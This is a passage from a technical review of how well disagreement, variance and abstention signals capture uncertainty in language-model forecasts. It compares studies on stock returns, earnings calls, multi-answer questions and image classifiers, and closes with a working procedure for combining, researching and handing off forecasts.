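| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | +0.41 | 14.31 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 | +0.05 | 16.91 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 | +0.29 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | −0.10 | 30.03 |

The error of both the frameworks and the no-change forecast, which uses no advice, doubled from the lowest quarter to the highest. Relative to that forecast, the frameworks did 0.52 points better in the highest quarter than in the lowest, with a 95% interval from 1.74 points better to 0.69 points worse.

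That interval does not rule out a small useful signal, which would have been hard to detect in this test. The frameworks usually predicted small returns, with a median size of 3.16 points, and their error can differ from the error of a no-change forecast by at most the size of the prediction. Their predictions also had a correlation of only 0.03 with actual returns. If the frameworks had almost no skill, their disagreement could hardly indicate when they were skilful.

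Past volatility appears to account for most of the pattern. Ramdowar measured it from the previous 60 daily returns and scaled it to the length of the forecast. Within each batch, its rank correlation with disagreement was between 0.56 and 0.69. In a regression that also included the size of the prediction and the recent price trend, a rise of one standard deviation in volatility was associated with an error about 43% larger. The estimate for disagreement was close to zero, with an interval from an error about 7% smaller to one about 8% larger.

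Low volatility was a better guide to easy cases than low disagreement, but its advantage depended heavily on the first batch. The average error was 7.97 points for the least volatile quarter of assets and 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. Without the first batch, the gap shrank from 2.34 points to 0.02.

Agreement about direction looked more useful only when Ramdowar averaged the frameworks' predictions. When at least six of the seven frameworks agreed on whether the price would rise, fall or stay flat, the average had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But one large prediction can outweigh several small ones in an average. When Ramdowar used the most common direction instead, accuracy was 53% under high agreement and 54% under low agreement. Choosing between the mean and the median of several probability forecasts could affect a test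 in the same way.

The study has limits as evidence about probability forecasts. It concerns percentage returns, all the advisers use Gemini, and the four forecast periods overlap, so one market shock could affect several of them. Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform and keeps the full outcome data private, although the results don't make the product look good.

### Disagreement about the same text

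Ramdowar's frameworks disagreed more about assets that were hard to predict. Models can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with how hard the case is. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether disagreement between their seven models reflected ambiguity that also affected analysts and investors. To measure disagreement, they put each model's scores on a common scale, took the standard deviation across models and averaged it over the thirteen measures.

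Boustanifar and Mansouri then tested whether this disagreement was related to five outcomes: the error and spread of analysts' next-quarter forecasts, and the trading volume, return variance and gap between buying and selling prices around the call. They found no significant relation with any of them after controlling for company size and valuation, the earnings surprise, earlier analyst coverage and disagreement, industry and quarter.

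This is indirect evidence about forecasting, because the models described a text and predicted nothing. Averaging over thirteen measures may also have hidden a relation that held for only one or two. But the study does show one source of the disagreement. When managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs on a call, OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen gave it 0, though both models' explanations mentioned the tariffs. The models apparently used the same facts but different definitions of political risk. Two forecasting models that interpret a question's resolution criteria differently would disagree in the same way, and further research about the event would not resolve the disagreement.

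Some of the disagreement between models came from counting errors. When the researchers asked what share of the words in a text were specific, such as names and dates, the models' total word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. The average correlation between models was 0.23, and it rose to 0.47 when the researchers substituted the true word counts.

Disagreement between models tracked error better in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), where three models scored party manifestos for the 2024 European elections. The standard deviation of the models' scores correlated with the distance between their combined score and experts' scores, at 0.36 for environmental protection and 0.43 for climate change. But GPT-4o judged only 4% of sentences to be on topic, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. For some parties, the disagreement therefore reflected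 how few sentences GPT-4o had scored, and the researchers call the signal only suggestive.

### What disagreement among economists leaves out

Economists have long used disagreement among forecasters as a substitute for uncertainty, which surveys often don't measure directly. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, showed what this leaves out. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a common part λ, which affects everyone equally, and an individual part ε, which averages zero across the group. Forecasts differ only through the individual parts. If the two parts are unrelated, then

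average forecast uncertainty = Var(λ) + disagreement

Disagreement among forecasters leaves out the variability of future shocks that will affect every forecast at once. Suppose inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. In a calm period, when common shocks have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, total uncertainty is 0.5 points. If the shocks' standard deviation rises to 1.2 points and disagreement stays the same, total uncertainty rises to 1.24 points, and disagreement's share of the variance falls from 36% to 6%. Lahiri and Sheng conclude that disagreement's reliability as a measure of uncertainty depends on how stable the environment is and how far ahead people are forecasting. Density forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give whole probability distributions, supported this view.

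Disagreement among forecasters doesn't capture the errors they share. Some of these errors come from shocks that nobody could have foreseen, which a measure of only epistemic uncertainty should leave out, but others are mistakes that better forecasters would have avoided. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, observe that professional forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey tend to revise their forecasts only after conditions have changed. If they all react late, they make similar errors that their disagreement doesn't reveal.

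Glas (2020), whose work Ramdowar cites, found that the relation between disagreement and uncertainty also depends on the setting and on how researchers measure them. A threshold that works for one panel, variable or forecast horizon may therefore fail for another.

### Questions with several right answers

A more direct test needs questions for which researchers know the correct probabilities. For *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues built two sets of factual questions with several right answers each. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. To estimate the correct probabilities, they counted how often Wikipedia mentions each fact, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this distribution and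 the model's distribution over answers.

The researchers scored each measure by how often it gave the higher estimate to whichever of two questions had the higher true epistemic uncertainty. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges in the table cover six versions of open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they ran the same measures on trivia questions with one right answer.

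| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers, 468 questions | Several right answers, 2,553 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one model's answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Estimates of epistemic uncertainty by small models trained on the internal state | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |

Entropy works on the trivia questions because each has one right answer, so any probability a model gives to another answer is taken from the right one. When several answers are right, a model may spread its probability because it hasn't learned the answer or because it has learned all of them. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's predicted distribution can always tell these cases apart. Similarly, a 60% forecast has an excess error of zero if the event's probability is 60%, but 0.36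 if the event is impossible.

They prove a similar result for disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives an event a 0% chance and another gives it 100%. Their disagreement is as large as it can be, but if the event's true chance is 50%, their average forecast is exactly right.

These proofs show that the measures can fail on individual questions. They don't rule out a measure that is right on average, and a correct second-order distribution only has to be right on average. The results in the table count more heavily against the measures, because on the smaller set, disagreement among three models did no better than guessing even on average.

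The study may not have measured ignorance. A model that knows all three parts of the fire triangle but always answers "oxygen" would count as highly uncertain, because its answers don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues got similar frequencies from two other collections of text, and small random changes to the frequencies did not alter their conclusions about measures based on a model's answers. But neither check shows that a knowledgeable model should reproduce those frequencies. Resolved forecasting questions avoid this objection, but their true probabilities are unknown.

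### Earlier results from image classifiers

Researchers had already found the two kinds of uncertainty hard to separate in much simpler systems. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on a curve with random noise that grew from left to right. Beyond the range of the training data, where epistemic uncertainty is greatest, the true noise kept growing, but an ensemble of networks estimated it as constant. Another method, Flipout, which randomly perturbs a network's weights, estimated zero epistemic uncertainty for some highly ambiguous pictures of faces.

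Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a much larger comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For the twelve methods that produced second-order distributions, they used entropy to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99 for some.

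Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is expected, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data and so less familiar to the network. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The formulas can easily produce the rest. For a Beta distribution, the aleatoric part of the variance is (α + β) times the epistemic part, so if a method gives every case about the same α + β, the two parts rise and fall together. With α + β fixed at 9, for example, the split is always 10% epistemic and 90% aleatoric.

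The researchers got a correlation of only 0.15 by combining two estimators, an ordinary network's uncertainty and a measure of how far a picture was from the training data in the network's internal representation. The distance measure was the best method for spotting corrupted pictures, probably because it was the only one trained specifically on corruptions of the same severity. It had almost no relation to disagreement among human labellers, which served as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but it also did not predict which ordinary pictures the network would misclassify. An estimate can therefore be well separated from aleatoric uncertainty and still be useless for predicting errors on familiar kinds of cases.

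### The results side by side

| Study | Measure | Control for difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Stated confidence | None | No consistent relation to the Brier score |
| Dai and colleagues | Sampling variance, 3 or 10 runs | None | Score rises, then flattens |
| Dai and colleagues | BBC's variance | None | Score rises steadily |
| Renda and colleagues | Width of stated distributions | Fixed quantities, so almost no chance | Weak relation to error, varying by dataset |
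| Ramdowar | Disagreement among seven prompt frameworks | No-change forecast and past volatility | No clear relation to excess error |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Disagreement among seven models | Company traits and earlier analyst disagreement | No significant relation to analysts' errors |
| *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* | Disagreement among three models | None | Correlations of 0.36 and 0.43 with error |
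| Lahiri and Sheng | Disagreement among economists | Separate term for common shocks | Disagreement covers only part of total uncertainty |
| Tomov and colleagues | Entropy, model disagreement and internal states | Estimated true answer distribution | Close to guessing when several answers are right |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | Entropy split of second-order distributions | Disagreement among human labellers | The two parts have rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 |

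## Using the estimate to combine forecasts, seek evidence or abstain

An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if it changes a decision, and many decisions would stay the same even if the estimate were perfect.

### When variance changes a decision

For a single bet at fixed odds, only the mean of the forecast distribution matters. Suppose a contract costs 55 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, so under either one the buyer has a 60% chance of gaining 45 cents and a 40% chance of losing 55. The expected profit is 5 cents in both cases, and the risk is the same.

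Variance matters when the buyer can learn more before deciding. If research revealed the event probability p, the buyer would buy only when p was above 55%. The expected profit would rise from 5 cents to about 11 cents under Beta(3, 2), but only to about 6 cents under Beta(30, 20), so the research is worth about 6 cents under the first distribution and 1 cent under the second. If the contract cost 20 cents, the research would be worth less than 0.2 cents even under Beta(3, 2), because p would almost never be low enough to change the decision.

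Variance also matters when several bets depend on the same unknown probability. If N events share one probability and are otherwise independent, the variance of the number that happen is

N m(1−m) + N(N−1) v

The part due to chance grows in proportion to N, while the part due to v grows roughly with N² and so dominates in a large portfolio. The table shows the results for someone who buys 100 such contracts for $55.

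| Belief about p | Expected profit | Standard deviation of the number of events | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is exactly 0.6 | $5 | 4.9 | 13% |
| Beta(30, 20) | $5 | 8.4 | about 25% |
| Beta(3, 2) | $5 | 20.5 | 38% |

Real questions rarely have exactly the same probability, but many forecasts can depend on one assumption, such as how fast a central bank will cut rates. An investor who is unsure of that assumption should bet less in total, even if each bet looks attractive on its own.

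### Pulling a forecast toward a prior

Disagreement between runs can also justify changing the forecast itself. In shrinkage, a forecaster moves the average of the runs toward a prior estimate, and moves it further when the runs disagree more. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a version of this for BLF, the system whose five runs disagreed about WorldAtlas.

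The method works in log-odds. It assumes that the runs scatter around an unknown value θ with variance σ², and that θ itself comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The prior mean μ is the log-odds of a market price or historical base rate if one is available, and otherwise 0, which corresponds to 50%. If the K runs have an average log-odds of ȳ, the best estimate of θ is

αȳ + (1 − α)μ, where α = Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²)

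For example, suppose five runs have an average log-odds of 1.5, or 82%, with τ² = 1 and μ = 0. If σ² = 0.25, then α = 5/5.25 = 0.95 and the forecast falls only to 81%. If σ² = 4, then α = 5/9 = 0.56 and the forecast falls to 70%.

With fifty runs and the same variance of 4, α would be 0.93 and the forecast 80%. The correction shrinks as K grows because θ is the model's long-run average answer, not the event's log-odds. The formula therefore corrects for having too few runs, but not for an error they all share.

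Murphy also describes a simpler rule, α = max(f, 1 − c × s), where s is the standard deviation of the runs in log-odds and f is the lowest weight the runs can receive. This rule doesn't depend on K, so the same amount of disagreement lowers the weight equally however many runs there are. Cross-validation sets f and c to the values that work best on questions left out of the fitting.

An early version of *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reported that shrinking forecasts toward 50% improved scores by 3 to 7 points on 113 Metaculus questions, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. That scale is logarithmic and penalises confident mistakes heavily, which favours shrinkage. The conference abstract still lists "shrunken logit-space averaging" among the system's three main ideas. But cross-validation on ForecastBench, the larger benchmark, selected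 no shrinkage (α = 1), and the current version reports the same result.

Murphy's early explanation was that market prices and data tools held the runs close together, leaving little variance to correct. That can't be the whole reason, because cross-validation also selected no shrinkage when the prompts left out market prices and base rates. The method also has a weakness, which is that a single outlier can inflate the variance. If four runs give 10% and one gives 80%, the log-odds average is 19%, and the formula with τ² = 1 and μ = 0 raises it to 27%. This makes the forecast worse if the four runs that agreed were right.

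### Shrinkage compared with averaging

Yuan and colleagues, unlike Murphy, shrank each forecast toward the average for its group of related questions. They measured error with the Brier score on actual outcomes, so their percentages are changes in total error, including the part due to chance. Each method in the table used the same ten runs per question, and each change is relative to the score of a single run.

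| Use of the ten runs | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average them | −6.6% |
| Shrink one run toward the group average, using the group's average variance | −0.9% |
| Shrink one run toward the group average, using each question's own variance | −1.6% |
| Shrink one run toward the group average in log-odds | +2.3% |
| Shrink one run toward zero | −1.2% |

Using each question's own variance was slightly better than using a group average, which suggests that sampling variance contained some useful information about individual questions. But averaging the runs used to calculate the variance helped four times as much.

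The group average was also an odd target because each group included the question's opposite, such as whether a bill would fail as well as whether it would pass. The probabilities of two opposites average 50% regardless of the evidence. A market price or base rate would be a more sensible prior.

Combining averaging with shrinkage would probably add little. The variance between these runs averages about 0.011, which adds only 0.0011 to the expected score of a ten-run mean, or 0.8% of that score. Shrinkage could gain more than that only by correcting an error that the runs share.

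Forecasts can also stay too close to 50%, as *AIA Forecaster* found with its own system. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%, lowered the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The same multiplication made Yuan and colleagues' forecasts worse, raising their Brier score by 1.7%. A correction therefore needs testing on the forecaster that will use it.

The reasoning behind the forecasts was more useful than their variance. Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, but only by 2.7% when the model saw the forecasts without the reasoning. A version that read ten runs of the same question instead of related questions lowered it by 8.9%. These gains were not significantly larger than the gain from averaging ten runs, but removing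 the reasoning made the score significantly worse. The reasoning may help because it can show which run has the better evidence, whereas the variance only measures how far apart the runs are.

### Searching where forecasts disagree

In *AIA Forecaster*, ten agents research a question independently and write down their reasoning. A supervising model identifies where they disagree and searches for facts that could resolve the disagreement, such as the correct base rate. It then produces a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system replaces the mean of the ten forecasts with the new one only if that rating is "high".

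| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor with search | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor without search | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |

Without search, the supervisor did worse than a plain average, and its written reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers. With search, it did better, but by only 0.0015, less than a quarter of the gain from multiplying the log-odds by √3.

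Murphy tried a version of this method with five BLF runs, and it did worse than a plain average on ForecastBench. The final model was given the reasoning from the runs but not their probabilities, and it could run its own searches. Murphy's short account doesn't mention a rule for discarding uncertain changes. If there was none, that could explain the result, since a language model that can overrule an average often seems to make it worse. BLF's runs also search step by step, so a further search may find little new evidence. These results don't show that disagreement is useless as a trigger for research, but they suggest keeping the average unless new evidence clearly resolves the disagreement.

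Sampling variance is a more reliable guide to where extra runs will help, because it measures the noise that averaging removes. Going from five runs to fifteen lowers the expected Brier score by 0.021 on a question where the standard deviation is 40 points, but by only 0.0002 where it is 4 points. A BLF run costs about 12 cents by Murphy's figures, so ten extra runs on each of 1,000 questions would cost about $1,250. Ten extra runs on only the 100 most variable questions would cost about $125 and could remove most of the noise.

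Running the model more times is not always the right response to an uncertain forecast. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of how AI agents handle uncertainty, distinguishes agents that decline to answer from those that diagnose the cause of their uncertainty or ask for clarification. A forecasting system can diagnose the cause by checking which changes make its forecasts disagree.

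| Where forecasts differ | What to try |
|---|---|
| Between runs with the same evidence | Average more runs |
| Between runs with different search results | Check the facts that only some runs found |
| Between wordings of the question | Ask the question's author what counts as a Yes |
| Between models | Compare their reasoning and check the claims they dispute |

### Choosing what to learn

Searching for evidence takes time and money, so a forecaster has to decide which questions to research. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) proposes a rule for AI agents that exchange information. An agent holds a Beta distribution for each proposition and seeks information about the proposition whose distribution has the highest variance.

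The question with the highest variance isn't always the one most worth gathering evidence on, even in the urn example. The expected squared change in the forecast after one more draw is v / (α + β + 1), where v is the variance, and this is also the expected improvement in the Brier score. Beta(4, 4) has a slightly higher variance than Beta(1, 4), at 0.028 compared with 0.027. But one draw improves the expected score by 0.0031 under Beta(4, 4) and by 0.0044 under Beta(1, 4), because a belief based on less evidence moves further. Estimating how much the available evidence would change the forecast is therefore better than ranking questions by variance alone.

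Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, define epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from seeing more data. To estimate it without collecting more data, they have the model generate some. They tested the method by translating 500 English sentences into Tamil and 500 into Kurdish. The model started with four example translations. Five times, it then generated and translated four more sentences similar to the one being translated. If the best translation of the original sentence depended heavily on which generated examples the model was given, more real examples would probably help.

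One translation study used the estimate to decide which sentences to send to a more expensive translator, the same model with 128 real examples in its prompt. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choosing the sentences with the highest epistemic uncertainty gave clearly better translations than choosing at random. Choosing by total uncertainty did not always beat random choice, because some sentences have many good translations however many examples the model is given. In five of six combinations of model and language, the epistemic measure beat total uncertainty in more than 75% of resamples of the data.

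These are older models, and the task is translation rather than forecasting. But with the Brier score, the same definition gives Var(q), the variance of the forecast after seeing the evidence. A forecaster can estimate it by listing what a search might find. Suppose a model gives a merger a 60% chance. It predicts that a search of regulatory filings is equally likely to raise the forecast to 85% or lower it to 35%, so Var(q) is 0.0625. It predicts that a search for analysts' comments is equally likely to move the forecast to 62% or 58%, so Var(q) is only 0.0004. The filings are the better place to search, provided the model's predictions about what they contain are reasonable. Researchers could check such predictions by comparing them with how far forecasts actually move.

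BBC's variance is little help with this choice, because the calibrator never sees the evidence.

### Abstaining and handing questions to people

Sometimes no practical search will help, and the system must issue the forecast, decline, or hand the question to a person. High total uncertainty isn't a good reason to decline, because an insurer, for example, can still use a well-founded forecast of 50%. It also isn't a good reason to hand over the question, because a person can't predict a fair coin toss any better than the model can.

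Whether to hand a question to a person depends on whether the person would forecast it better. If v is correct, handing it over lowers the expected Brier score by v minus the person's own excess error, both measured against the same event probability. If the person's excess error is 0.01, handing over a question with a Beta(3, 2) belief lowers the expected score by 0.03. Handing over one with a Beta(30, 20) belief raises it by about 0.005, which makes the forecast worse even if the person works for free.

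In practice v is usually too large or too small, so the threshold has to come from past resolved questions on which the model and the people who would take over both made forecasts with the same information date. The result for each possible threshold is the average score over all the questions, using the model's forecast when v is below the threshold and the human forecast when it is above, plus the cost of the people's time. The threshold should be chosen on older questions and tested once on newer ones, because trying many thresholds will make the best one look better than it is.

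Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions, 200 of which are above the threshold:

| | Model's Brier score | Human Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 800 questions below the threshold | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 200 questions above the threshold | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| All questions | 0.120 | 0.118 |

Handing over the 200 questions gives an overall score of 0.114, better than using either forecaster for everything. If the people had also scored 0.200 on those questions, the handover would have gained nothing, but the model's score on the questions it kept would still be 0.100. Someone who reported only that score would conclude that the rule worked, when it had just left the model the easy questions, as happened with Ramdowar's investment forecasts.

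Even 200 questions is a small sample. If the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of up to 0.014 from chance. As with retention curves, the baseline to beat is a rule that picks the forecasts closest to 50%.

### Letting the model decide when to decline

A simpler design would tell the model to decline when a question is unpredictable. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested twelve frontier models on questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

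Seeing a panel affected the models more than whether its numbers were real. In a related experiment, models gave a probability 24.5% of the time without a panel, 37.6% with a panel of real data and 36.8% with a panel in which every number was invented. Four of the twelve models never gave a probability, whatever they were shown, and three nearly always did.

Aggarwal counts any probability as a failure to decline, which is a harsh standard because 50% is a good forecast when a question is close to a coin toss. When the count included only forecasts at least 15 percentage points from 50%, the failure rate with the full panel was 7.5% instead of 54%. Weather questions had a similar problem, as Aggarwal acknowledges. The panel showed a rain probability from weather models, and a language model may have been right to repeat it.

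Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a model's own choice to decline, because the stated probabilities hardly changed while the rate of declining swung by almost 50 percentage points. Requiring models to classify a question before acting helped. They called it unknowable 90% of the time and gave a probability for only 0.4% of the questions they had called unknowable.

The study also shows that an abstention test can easily mislead. If every test question is unpredictable, a model that always declines gets a perfect score. Aggarwal therefore added questions that the panel could answer, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, and no model declined any of them. But in those tests all the unpredictable questions contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so declining every question with that word would also have earned a perfect score. A test for forecasters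 should include questions about the future that good research can answer.

### A working procedure

1. Write down the decision, the probability at which it would change, and the information that the forecast should reflect.
2. Make at least five runs, each with its own search, and use a second model if possible. Average the probabilities.
3. If every plausible forecast leads to the same decision, stop. Otherwise, find out whether the disagreement comes from the runs, the evidence, the wording or the models.
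4. Run the search most likely to change the forecast. Keep the average unless the new evidence clearly settles the disagreement.
5. Apply shrinkage, or move forecasts away from 50%, only if doing so improved scores on past questions from the same system.
6. Hand the question to a person if its uncertainty is above a threshold set on older questions and people did better than the model on questions like it.

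The entry for each forecast should also give the number of runs, their standard deviation, what varied between them, the date of the latest evidence, and a market price or base rate for comparison. It should label the spread "sampling variance" or "disagreement between models", depending on what was measured, and name the most important missing fact. For the merger, the entry might read, "The forecast is 60%, the mean of ten runs from two models, each with its own search. The standard deviation is 14 points. The latest evidence is from 3 June, and the market price is 52%. We don't know whether the regulator has asked the companies to sell any assets."
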